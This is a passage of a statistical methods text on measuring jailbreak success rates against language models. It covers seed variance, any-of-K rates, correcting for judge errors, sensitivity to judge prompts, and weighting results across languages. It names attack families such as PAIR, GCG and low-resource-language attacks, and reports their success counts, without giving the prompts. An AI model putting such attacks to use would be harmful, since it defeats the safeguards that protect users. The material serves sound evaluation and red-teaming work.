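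A tester with 100 questions would need about 50 templates to keep the standard deviation below four points. A tester with only 20 templates would gain almost nothing by writing more questions for each, since going from five to ten questions per template lowers the standard deviation by about 2%.

The pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in a full test, so a pilot is worthwhile only if the tester reuses its estimate. For coding tasks, the public results of three earlier systems were enough for the estimate. The paper doesn't test jailbreaks, and ρ depends on the model and the requests, so red teams should estimate it from their own logs. A red team with a fixed budget should normally spend it on more templates and testers before adding variants of the attacks it already has.

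### When repeated runs disagree

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, studied how much jailbreak results vary between runs by testing four attacks on five open models with five random seeds, the starting values that determine a program's random choices. For most combinations of attack, model and judge, the success rate varied by up to 20 percentage points between seeds, and in one case by 50. They attribute the largest difference partly to an evaluation set of only ten prompts, where a change in the result of one prompt moves the success rate by ten points. If each of ten prompts succeeds half the time, the gap between the highest and lowest of five independent runs would average about 37 points, so a 20-point spread is unremarkable.

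They also counted how many prompts succeeded on all ten evaluations. This lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points, and they conclude that rates from a single evaluation are inflated. But the two rates measure different things. A prompt that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of working ten times in a row, but 90% is still the correct success rate for someone who will try it once.

The paper calculates Wilson intervals for its rates using the number of prompt-seed pairs as *n*, which it gives as 1,000 prompts × 5 seeds = 5,000. This treats the five runs of a prompt as five unrelated prompts. At a 50% rate, the resulting margin is ±1.4 points. It should be ±2.6 points if the correlation between runs of the same prompt is ρ = 0.6, and ±3.1 if the five runs always agree. The published intervals could therefore be up to √5, or about 2.2, times too narrow for a claim about prompts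 in general.

The ten-prompt evaluation set is a larger problem, because the appendix that defines the intervals refers to 1,000 prompts. If a rate came from ten prompts with five runs each, the margin with ρ = 0.6 would be about ±23 points. Readers need the number of distinct requests behind each rate to know which margin applies.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, doesn't remove the problem. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce noise, because it changes the behaviour under study. It also may not eliminate the noise. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero, and the rate of exact matches was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

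### Intervals for any-of-K rates

An any-of-*K* rate, the share of requests that succeed at least once in *K* attempts, needs its own interval. In the simplest case, *K* equals the number of attempts made at each request, so each request gives a single yes or no and the tester can use the Wilson interval with the number of requests as *n*. In the example, 18 of the 50 requests succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so the any-of-10 rate is 36%, with an interval from 24.1% to 49.9%.

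For a smaller *K*, the tester can compute the standard error from the 50 unbiased per-request estimates or resample whole requests. The any-of-5 rate in the example is 33.7% ± 12.7 points.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, used a different bootstrap, and their own check shows a problem with it. They made 100 attempts at each of 100 requests. In each bootstrap round, they drew 100 requests at random, then drew a new number of successes for each from its observed success rate. A request with one success in 100 attempts has a 37% chance of getting none in the second draw, and it then counts as a request that never succeeds. A request with no successes will always get none, because its observed rate is zero, even if its true rate is higher. The second draw can therefore remove requests from the any-of-100 count but never add any.

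The team simulated tests in which every attempt had a 1% chance of success, giving a true any-of-100 rate of 63.4%. The nominal 95% interval contained this rate in only 4% of the simulated datasets. The second draw lowers the bootstrap rates to about 47% on average, so most of the intervals fall below the true rate. The researchers disclose this fault and use only the lower limit, as a cautious bound on how well their attack works. A developer who used the upper limit as evidence of safety would understate the risk.

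The Wilson interval avoids the bias here because *K* equals the number of attempts. For the paper's main result, an any-of-100 rate of 67%, the Wilson interval is 57.3% to 75.4%, while the published interval is 51% to 70%. For another model with a rate of 15%, the Wilson interval is 9.3% to 23.3%, and the published interval is 5% to 17%. When the team repeated that second test, the any-of-100 rate dropped from 15% to 8%, although the one-shot rate barely changed, from 0.22% to 0.20%. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, whether they fall on 8 requests or 15 is largely luck.

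Making more than *K* attempts per request makes each request's any-of-*K* estimate more precise. *One Success Isn't Reliability* gives an exact formula for the standard error of this estimate. If a request succeeds on 10% of attempts, the standard error of its any-of-10 estimate is 48 percentage points after 10 attempts, 29 after 20, and 19 after 40. *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026), a paper on text generation, recommends two to four times *K* attempts. As with one-shot rates, extra attempts can't replace testing more requests.

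Clustered requests remain a problem. When Qiu applied the ρ-based correction to any-of-16 scores, the intervals covered the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with 10. Qiu advises labelling such intervals as uncalibrated.

### Projecting to more attempts

A tester who can't afford *K* attempts at each request needs a model of how the requests differ. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the requests' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of successes per request then follows a beta-binomial distribution. The researchers choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and the any-of-*K* rate is

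1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *K* − 1)/(α + β + *K* − 1)].

For large *K*, the share of requests that have never succeeded shrinks in proportion to *K*^(−α). The version that worked best in most of their tests starts from the measured any-of-*n* rate *A*ₙ and projects it forward:

1 − (1 − *A*ₙ)(*n*/*K*)^α.

A 20% success rate and ρ = 0.6 correspond to α = 0.13, so the example's 36% within ten attempts rises to about 53% within 100. The projection also has an interval, which comes from the uncertainty in α and β and narrows as the number of requests grows.

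Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts. They report an average error of 1.66 points in their abstract and 1.25 in their introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Either would be a good result, but the projection depends on the requests that have never succeeded, and the data provide the least information about those. If half of the 32 such requests in the example can never succeed, no number of attempts will raise the rate above 68%. The beta model excludes this possibility because it assumes that every request eventually succeeds.

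Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried a variant that allows for requests that never succeed. It gave any-of-100 rates of 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3% for three models whose measured rates were 67%, 22% and 15%. Because it didn't reproduce the data it was fitted to, they drew no conclusions about larger numbers of attempts. They attribute the poor fit to the assumption of a single beta distribution, because some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt and many others only rarely.

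More flexible models may fit such data better. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a mixture of several beta distributions and derives intervals from it. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a scaled beta-binomial model directly to the counts. It also explains why testers shouldn't fit a line to the rates for different values of *K* and use the regression's standard errors. Those rates come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others.

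Before using any of these models, a tester can fit it to the first ten attempts at each request and check whether it predicts the success rate measured at 100 attempts. If a rate is for more attempts than anyone made, the report should label it "projected" and name the model and the largest *K* tested.

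## Correcting for mistakes by the judge

The intervals so far assume that every verdict by the judge is correct. Two rates describe a judge's accuracy. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. In practice, careful human readers decide which successes and failures are real by applying the tester's definition of success.

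Suppose a share *p* of the attacks really succeed. The judge counts a share TPR of these and a share FPR of the other 1 − *p*, so

expected observed rate = TPR × *p* + FPR × (1 − *p*).

Solving for *p* gives

corrected rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose the judge in the invented test has a TPR of 0.90 in both languages, but an FPR of 0.02 in English and 0.15 in Swahili, which it handles less well. Correcting for these errors lowers System A's English rate from 7% to (0.07 − 0.02)/0.88, or 5.7%, and its Swahili rate from 35% to (0.35 − 0.15)/0.75, or 26.7%. The gap between the languages shrinks from 28 points to 21, so the judge's errors accounted for a quarter of the original gap.

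The two kinds of mistake cancel out when the true rate equals FPR/(FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 17% for the English judge and 60% for the Swahili one. The observed rate is too high below that point and too low above it. Since most attack success rates are low, false positives usually distort the observed rate more than missed successes do.

### Uncertainty about the judge

Testers have to estimate the TPR and FPR from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include it in the standard error of the corrected rate:

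√[ *o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *c*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + *c*² TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁ ] / (TPR − FPR).

Here *o* is the observed rate over *n* responses, *c* is the corrected rate, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of real failures and real successes in the labelled sample. To compute the interval, Lee and colleagues add a few artificial successes and failures to each count, much as Agresti and Coull do, and restrict the interval to between 0% and 100%.

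The table applies this to system A, with 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled successes in each language.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---:|---:|
| Successes according to the judge | 28/400 | 7/20 |
| Observed rate | 7.0% | 35.0% |
| Wilson interval, ignoring the judge's mistakes | 4.9% to 9.9% | 18.1% to 56.7% |
| Corrected rate | 5.7% | 26.7% |
| Interval if the TPR and FPR were known exactly | 3.3% to 9.0% | 4.2% to 55.6% |
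| Interval with the TPR and FPR estimated from labels | 0.3% to 9.7% | 1.7% to 56.4% |

In English, more than half of the variance now comes from uncertainty about the judge, so labelling more responses would narrow the interval more than sending more requests. In Swahili, most of the variance still comes from having only 20 responses. The uncorrected intervals for the two languages are far apart, but the corrected ones overlap.

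At a low success rate, the middle term under the square root contributes far more than the last one, so labelled failures are more useful than labelled successes. A random sample of 200 English responses, with about 11 real successes and 189 real failures, would therefore work slightly better than the even split in the table.

This correction is for tests with more responses than people can read. It is unnecessary for 20 responses, because a Swahili speaker can label them all without the judge.

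### When the correction gives an impossible rate

The corrected rate is negative whenever the observed rate is below the FPR. For system B, the judge counted two successes among the 15 Swahili fraud requests, an observed rate of 13.3%, and the formula gives a corrected rate of −2.2%. An observed rate above the TPR would give a corrected rate above 100%.

Across all 20 Swahili requests, the correction reduces B's observed rate of 15% to exactly zero. If B had refused every request, a judge with a false positive rate of 0.15 would still report three successes on average. But the interval runs from 0% to 30%, so the result is also consistent with a system that fails on a quarter of requests.

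Testers who raise a negative corrected rate to zero should also publish the original value. If they do this for many small cells and then average them, the average will be too high, because the estimates that were too high are left unchanged.

Such results become more common as the TPR and FPR get closer together. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends publishing the difference between them, Youden's *J*, with its own interval. If *J* is 0.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If *J* is zero, the verdicts contain no information about the true rate.

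### How much judges disagree with people

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 responses, each labelled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, and the others were small general-purpose language models instructed to grade the responses. Gao reports the judges' *recall* (another name for the TPR) and their *precision*, the share of responses they marked as successes that really were. These figures imply the following rates.

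| Judge | TPR | FPR | Observed rate | Observed rate × precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 52.9% | 44.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| **Human majority** | | | **45.3%** | |

The same responses therefore have a success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. A judge can be right nearly every time it reports a success and still miss most successes. Gao didn't tune the instructions or test any leading commercial models, so these results don't show that language models in general make poor judges.

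The last column shows a simpler correction that Gao suggests for judges that report too many successes. It works well for the HarmBench classifier but can't add back the successes that the other three judges missed. It also depends on the true rate in the labelled sample. If 5% of attacks on another system actually succeeded, then with the same TPR and FPR, the HarmBench classifier would report 20%. Multiplying that by the precision of 0.835 from Gao's sample would give 16.7%, more than three times the true rate. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision on the data being reported.

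### How the judge changes the ranking of attacks

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, the success counts of all eight attacks changed when the scoring rule changed. The low-resource-language attack changed most, falling from 144 successes to four. The table gives successes out of 150 for each attack (50 requests to each of three models). The rubric-based judge is a language model with written scoring instructions.

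| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Rubric-based judge |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low-resource languages | 144 | 94 | 4 |
| PAIR | 137 | 69 | 31 |
| Rewriting | 132 | 23 | 34 |
| DeepInception | 99 | 0 | 56 |
| GCG | 99 | 32 | 40 |
| AutoDAN | 95 | 10 | 55 |
| PAP | 93 | 10 | 79 |
| ICA | 21 | 2 | 23 |

Which judge is stricter depends on the attack. The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, while the rubric-based judge found 56, but the classifier found 90 more successes than the rubric-based judge for the low-resource-language attack.

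A single pair of error rates couldn't correct the keyword results either. If the rubric-based judge were always right, keyword matching would have an FPR of at least 96% (140 of 146) for the low-resource-language attack and at most 17% (21 of 127) for ICA. Testers who compare attacks therefore need labeled responses from each attack.

The rubric-based judge may also be wrong, since nobody checked it against independent human labels. It runs on Qwen3-30B, the same model that wrote the prompts for PAP and guided the search for PAIR. PAP ranked first under this judge, which scored it as successful on all 50 requests to one model. Some of that success may reflect a standard for convincing answers shared by the prompt writer and the judge.

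The researchers also changed the number of attempts for two attacks on the model Vicuna, keeping the rubric-based judge. At first, DeepInception had one response per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rewriting attack ran five searches of up to five rounds each and succeeded on 64%. When the researchers gave DeepInception five responses and the rewriting attack only one search of up to five rounds, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewriting attack fell to 16%. Cutting the searches to one removed four starting points as well as most of the attempts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The researchers ran the full experiment only once and don't claim that any difference is statistically significant.

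In another experiment, they sent each of the 50 unchanged requests to Llama 2 100 times. The share of requests with at least one success was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric-based judge. One researcher's informal reading put it at about 42%. False successes build up over repeated attempts, so you can't use the FPR for a single response to correct an any-of-*K* rate. The labelled sample for such a rate should consist of whole requests with all their responses.

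### How the judge's instructions change the ranking of models

A language-model judge's scores also depend on how its instructions are worded. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) used 12 versions of the same grading task with one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to score six models' responses to 400 HarmBench requests. DeepSeek V3's rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the versions. Most of this range came from wording alone, because versions with the same structure and the same description of the judge's role still differed by up to 20.1 points.

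The order of the models changed less than their rates. Kendall's tau for two rankings is the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so identical rankings score 1 and reversed ones score −1. Tau averaged 0.89 over all pairs of prompts, with an interval of 0.80 to 0.96. Six models form 15 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means that two prompts typically disagreed on the order of about one pair.

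The disagreements were mostly among the middle-ranked models. When Zhang resampled the requests, the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt in 83.6% of the resamples. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt. The order of the two models with the lowest rates, MiniMax M2 and GPT-4.1, depended on the prompt in 51.5% of the resamples, although Zhang calls the safest position stable.

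Results for copyright requests, a quarter of the list, differed by as much as 39.6 points between judge prompts, while no other category differed by more than 5.4. A tester who left out the copyright requests would probably find the judge much more consistent. Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which prompt was the most accurate. But a TPR and FPR measured with one prompt don't apply to another. After changing the prompt, the tester can remeasure both by running the new version of the judge on the responses that already have human labels.

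Combining two judges raises a similar question. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on Korean requests that included images, with GPT-5 nano and Qwen3-235B as judges. The test has one part for general risks and another for risks specific to Korean culture.

| What counts as a success | Average rate, general risks | Average rate, Korean risks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both judges say so | 19.2% | 13.8% |
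| GPT-5 nano says so | 33.1% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-235B says so | 24.0% | 23.3% |
| Either judge says so | 37.9% | 30.9% |

The choice of rule roughly doubled the average rate, but in each part the most and least vulnerable models were the same under all four rules. The order of the models in between did change. Tau between the "either" ranking and the others fell as low as 0.52, which with 12 models corresponds to about 16 of the 66 pairs changing order. Kim and colleagues' conclusion that the rule affects only the level of the rates and not the order of the models is therefore too strong. A buyer could rely on the test to identify the most and least vulnerable models, but not to choose between two models in the middle.

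### Combining the judge with human labels

The Rogan-Gladen formula is only one way to use human labels. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the success rate that people found in a random sample and adjusts it by what the judge saw elsewhere:

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the full test − judge's rate in the sample).

The original method sets λ to 1. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. Fiedler shows that with many unlabelled responses, the best value is about *p*(1 − *p*)*J*/[*o*(1 − *o*)]. A useless judge has a *J* of zero, so λ is also zero and the tester reports the human rate.

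Suppose a judge labels 600 of 5,000 responses as successes. The tester also has both human and judge verdicts for another 200 responses, drawn at random from the same test. Humans label 20 of these as successes and 180 as failures. The judge correctly labels 18 of the 20 successes but wrongly labels 8 of the 180 failures as successes.

| Method | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | ±0.9 points |
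| People alone | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 8.8% | ±3.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 9.0% | ±3.2 points |
| PPI++, λ = 0.68 | 9.3% | ±2.8 points |

Using the judge alone gives by far the smallest margin, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's mistakes. Among the methods that use human labels, PPI++ is the most precise here. Fiedler cites a 2026 comparison by Chen and others that also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen.

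The advantage depends on the labelled sample being representative. Suppose the tester had instead labelled 100 successes and 100 failures, to measure the judge's two error rates equally well. The success rate by human labels in that sample would be 50% by design, and prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give 14.8%. Rogan-Gladen would still give 8.8%, because it uses only the judge's TPR and FPR. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

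They also worked out when Rogan-Gladen is better than ignoring the judge and reporting the success rate from human labels on a random sample of the same size. Even with unlimited responses for the judge to score, a judge that is right 90% of the time on both successes and failures helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. At 95% accuracy the range is 6% to 94%, and at 85% the judge never helps. Lee and colleagues checked seven judges against human preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, and none was good enough to help.

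For the Swahili judge in the invented test, Rogan-Gladen would give a slightly less precise estimate than the human labels alone. PPI++ would give the precision of nearly twice as many human labels. Testers who can draw a random sample should therefore use PPI++, and keep Rogan-Gladen for labelled samples that contain a deliberately chosen share of successes.

### Why each language and system needs its own labels

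Sharing one labelled sample between two systems saves money, but it requires the judge to have the same TPR and FPR on both. Equal accuracy isn't enough, as an example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows. Half of the attacks really succeed against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. But its TPR is 0.76 and its FPR 0.16 on one system, compared with 0.90 and 0.30 on the other, so the observed success rates are 46% and 60%.

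Judges' error rates differ between real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which two judges often mistook for harmful compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake with other models.

Fiedler shows how a shared sample can affect a comparison, using biology questions from the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy on them was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at marking Gemma's answers (*J* = 0.09) than Qwen's (*J* = 0.38).

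| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3 | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

This judge was too inaccurate for any formula to correct. With shared labels, the correction increased the error and put the wrong model ahead with false confidence. Separate labels removed that false confidence, but the Rogan-Gladen interval was then too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but exaggerated its lead, and its interval missed the true value.

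Languages need separate labels for the same reason. Kim and colleagues found that their judge, Qwen3-235B, gave different verdicts on Korean material depending on whether its instructions were in English or Korean. It classed one response about manipulating photos as unsafe with English instructions and safe with Korean ones. They chose English instructions because human reviewers found that the judge oversimplified with Korean ones. However, they add that it also missed nuances in the Korean text.

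In a validation on 300 responses, the judge agreed with human annotators 81.3% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of the disagreements were false successes and how many were missed ones. If the sample were representative, the true rate behind the 30.9% average for Korean risks could be anywhere from 12.2% to 49.6%. Even that range is only a rough guide, because the sample deliberately included extra politically and culturally sensitive cases. A table of the four combinations of human and judge verdicts would have let readers calculate the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR).

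Human labels contain mistakes too. When three Korean researchers from outside the project rated 110 of the test items, pairs of them agreed on whether an item was harmful only 73.9% of the time on average. At least two people should therefore label each response without seeing the judge's verdict or the name of the system, and the tester should publish how often the labelers agreed.

For one system in one language, the result of the 5,000-response test might read:

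> The judge counted 600 of 5,000 responses (12.0%) as successes. Two readers labelled a separate random sample of 200 responses from the same test without seeing the judge's verdicts, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge correctly counted 18 of the 20 successes they found, and wrongly counted eight of the 180 failures as successes. The success rate corrected with PPI++ is 9.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.6% to 12.1% that includes uncertainty from both samples. The appendix gives the judge's model version and full instructions.

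## Combining categories and languages of unequal size

A test in several languages and categories produces a rate for each cell, but buyers and regulators usually want one figure for the whole system. Almost every such figure is a weighted average of the group rates,

*R* = *w*₁*p̂*₁ + … + *w*_G*p̂*_G,

where the weights *w* add up to 1. For the invented systems A and B, the choice of weights determines which one looks safer. The table combines their three language rates in five ways and again assumes that the judge makes no mistakes.

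| Combined rate | Weight of each language | What it estimates | A | B |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pooled | Its share of the test, *n*_g/*n* | The rate on requests mixed like the test list | 10.0% ± 2.6 | 12.6% ± 2.9 |
| Equal-weighted | One third | The rate in an average language | 20.3% ± 7.6 | 14.0% ± 5.9 |
| Target-weighted | English 70%, Hindi 20%, Swahili 10% | The rate on requests in that mix | 12.2% ± 3.2 | 12.9% ± 3.1 |
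| Target-weighted | English 60%, Hindi 25%, Swahili 15% | The rate on requests in that mix | 14.1% ± 4.1 | 13.2% ± 3.6 |
| Worst-group | All on the language with the highest rate | The rate for an attacker who always uses the weakest language | 35.0% | 15.0% |

A has the lower rate in the first and third rows, and B in the other three. The margins are wide, and the next section addresses whether A and B truly differ.

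The pooled rate is the easiest to compute and is 50/500 for A and 63/500 for B. But it gives English a weight of 80% only because the testers wrote 400 of the 500 requests in English. That weight is a good choice if the list mirrors real use and a poor one if English requests were just easier to write.

Machine learning papers often call the pooled figure a micro-average and the equal-weighted one a macro-average. *GATE AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a test of attack-detection software, reports both and treats a large gap between them as a sign that results differ between large and small groups. System A has such a gap (10.0% pooled, 20.3% equal-weighted) because it fails most often in the languages with the fewest requests.

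An equal-weighted rate also depends on how the testers define the groups. Weighting the two harm categories equally, instead of the three languages, gives 9.1% for A and 11.9% for B, so A looks safer again. English still makes up 80% of the requests within each category. If the testers had counted British and American English as two languages, English would have half of the total weight instead of a third.

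Target weights avoid this problem, but the tester needs a population to take them from. The weights should reflect the language mix of harmful requests, which may differ from that of ordinary use. When the mix is uncertain, testers can calculate the shares at which the ranking changes. With Hindi fixed at 20%, A has the lower rate as long as Swahili's share is below 13%. A company that expects 5% to 10% of harmful requests to be in Swahili can choose A without knowing the exact figure. Some testers also want to weight by severity, so that a weapons failure counts more than a fraud failure. The result is then a risk score, and calling it a success rate would mislead readers.

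The same calculation works on published results. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 363 requests in US English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images. Its success rate is the share of human ratings that found at least mild harm. Pixtral Large had the highest overall rate at 41.2%, followed by Qwen Omni at 33.4%. In English, the rate was about 50% for Pixtral Large and 31% for Qwen Omni, but in Spanish it was 32% for Pixtral Large and 36% for Qwen Omni. With these figures, Pixtral Large has the higher weighted rate until Spanish makes up about 84% of the requests. A different panel rated each language, but a more lenient Spanish panel would have lowered both models' rates, so leniency alone probably doesn't explain the reversal.

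### The uncertainty of a combined rate

If the groups contain different, independently drawn requests, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

SE(*R*) = √[ *w*₁² *p̂*₁(1 − *p̂*₁)/*n*₁ + … + *w*_G² *p̂*_G(1 − *p̂*_G)/*n*_G ].

For A's equal-weighted rate, the three terms are as follows.

| Language | Requests | *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
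| English | 400 | 0.00016 | 1% |
| Hindi | 80 | 0.00190 | 14% |
| Swahili | 20 | 0.01138 | 85% |

The three variances add up to 0.0134. Each weight is 1/3, so dividing the sum by 9 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points. The 20 Swahili requests account for about 85% of the variance, so another 400 English requests would hardly change the margin of error.

The number of requests in a single evenly weighted sample that would give the same precision is roughly

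1 / ( *w*₁²/*n*₁ + … + *w*_G²/*n*_G ),

provided that the groups have similar rates. Here that is 138, so equal weighting makes the 500 requests about as informative as 138.

The formula for the standard error has the same flaw as the Wald interval, because a group without any successes appears to add no uncertainty. A better interval starts from the Wilson limits *l*_g and *u*_g of each group:

lower = *R* − √[ *w*₁²(*p̂*₁ − *l*₁)² + … + *w*_G²(*p̂*_G − *l*_G)² ],

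and likewise for the upper limit, with *u*_g − *p̂*_g in place of *p̂*_g − *l*_g and a plus sign before the root. This gives 14.1% to 28.3% for A's equal-weighted rate and 10.0% to 21.8% for B's. Both intervals extend further upwards than downwards, as they should for low rates from small groups.

Neither formula works for translations of the same requests, because results for the same request tend to agree across languages. The simplest remedy is to take each request's weighted average over languages, then compute the standard error from those averages. Data with several attempts at each request, or with requests that share templates, require the clustered methods described earlier.

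The worst-group rate needs different treatment because the tester picks the group after seeing the results. Suppose a system has a true rate of 15% in each of six languages and the tester sends 20 requests in each. On average, the highest of the six observed rates will be about 26%. Testing more languages increases this exaggeration.

For a cautious interval for the worst-group rate, the tester can use a higher confidence level for each group. With three languages, the tester divides the 5% error by three and computes three 98.3% intervals. The largest lower limit and the largest upper limit then bound the highest true rate with roughly 95% confidence or more. With Wilson limits, that gives 15.6% to 61.1% for A and 8.6% to 41.4% for B. B's lower limit comes from English, where B complied with 12% of 400 requests, although its highest observed rates are in Hindi and Swahili.

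Which system looks weakest can also depend on whether a report gives the average or the worst case. *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used 14 categories of attack to test whether seven models would leak an application's hidden instructions. Without defences, the best single attack succeeded 99% of the time on GPT-4 and 95% of the time on Llama 2 70B. The average success rate of the best attack in each category was 54% on GPT-4 and 70% on Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 was therefore the most vulnerable to an attacker who knew the best attack, while Llama 2 70B was the most vulnerable to an attacker who picked a category at random and used its best attack.

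### Two real lists with unequal groups

HarmBench has a standard subset of 200 requests. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) lists the categories.

| Category | Requests | Weight when pooled | Weight when equal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Illegal activities | 58 | 29.0% | 16.7% |
| Cybercrime | 40 | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Misinformation | 34 | 17.0% | 16.7% |
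| Chemical and biological | 28 | 14.0% | 16.7% |
| Other harmful | 21 | 10.5% | 16.7% |
| Harassment and bullying | 19 | 9.5% | 16.7% |

A system that complied with every request in one category and refused all the others would have a pooled rate of 9.5% to 29%, depending on the category, but an equal-weighted rate of 16.7% in every case.

Atil and colleagues ran all 200 requests in each of ten languages, so pooling weights the languages equally without any adjustment. The average can still differ widely from the rates in individual languages. Under one of their two jailbreaks, Claude Sonnet 4's unsafe response rate averaged 23.5% over the ten languages, but it was 0% in English and 47.5% in Swahili.

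The African Trust and Safety LLM Benchmark has much larger differences in sample size between languages. It comes from a public competition run by the GSMA, which represents mobile network operators, and the data science platform Zindi. According to GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, of which 4,216 remained after checking. The counts below are approximate because the organisers publish only percentages. The last column gives the margin of error for a 20% success rate, assuming independent tests.

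| Language | Share | Approximate tests | Margin at 20% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Swahili | 33.4% | 1,408 | ±2.1 points |
| Hausa | 21.6% | 911 | ±2.6 points |
| Yoruba | 14.1% | 594 | ±3.2 points |
| Igbo | 9.3% | 392 | ±4.0 points |
| Zulu | 6.4% | 270 | ±4.8 points |
| Afrikaans | 3.7% | 156 | ±6.3 points |
| Amharic | 3.3% | 139 | ±6.6 points |
| Akan | 3.2% | 135 | ±6.7 points |
| All others | 5.0% | 211 | |

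In a pooled rate, Swahili counts more than ten times as much as Akan. An average of the eight named languages' rates would give them equal weight, but the result from their 4,005 tests would be only about as precise as one from 2,080 tests split evenly among them.

The tech.africa news article *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* presents eight languages as the whole benchmark, though their shares add up to only 95%. A Zindi post by meganomaly (2026), *Final Scores Are Live 🙌 Congrats to the winners!*, lists 18 languages, plus tests that mix languages. The other ten languages therefore average at most about 21 tests each, too few for separate rates.

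The language mix reflects what participants chose to submit and what passed the checks. An attack had to produce the harmful behaviour reliably on the model it targeted, so the final set excludes failed attacks. The success rate on the targeted models would therefore be close to 100%, and comparing them with a new model would make the new one look safer than it is. The benchmark came out on 29 July 2026 without failure rates for any system, as tech.africa points out. Estimating a rate for deployed systems from it will require weights from another source.

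### When the pooled ranking contradicts every group

Systems A and B received the same requests, so their ranking changed only with the weights. If two systems receive different mixes of requests, pooling can reverse the ranking even when one system does better in every group, an effect called *Simpson's paradox*. Suppose testers sent systems C and D 100 requests each.

| | C | D |
|---|---:|---:|
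| English | 9/90 (10%) | 4/50 (8%) |
| Swahili | 4/10 (40%) | 18/50 (36%) |
| **Pooled** | **13/100 (13%)** | **22/100 (22%)** |

D has a lower rate than C in both languages but a higher pooled rate, because both systems are weak in Swahili, which made up half of D's requests and a tenth of C's.

Applying the same weights to both systems removes the effect. With C's mix of 90% English and 10% Swahili, D's rate would be 10.8%, which is 2.2 points below C's. Moving from that mix to D's own raises D's rate by 11.2 points, to 22%. The pooled gap of 9 points is the sum of these two differences (−2.2 + 11.2). Under any shared set of weights, D's rate is two to four points lower than C's.

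Different mixes can arise unintentionally. A team may add languages to its test after testing an older model, or test a new version mainly in the languages where the last one failed. API errors may also remove more Swahili responses for one system than for the other.

The pooled rates are still correct for some purposes, such as planning for how many incidents to expect. If the two mixes came from real traffic, D's operator would face failures on 22% of harmful requests and C's operator on 13%. C's lower rate doesn't mean that D's operator should switch to C, which would do worse on the same traffic.

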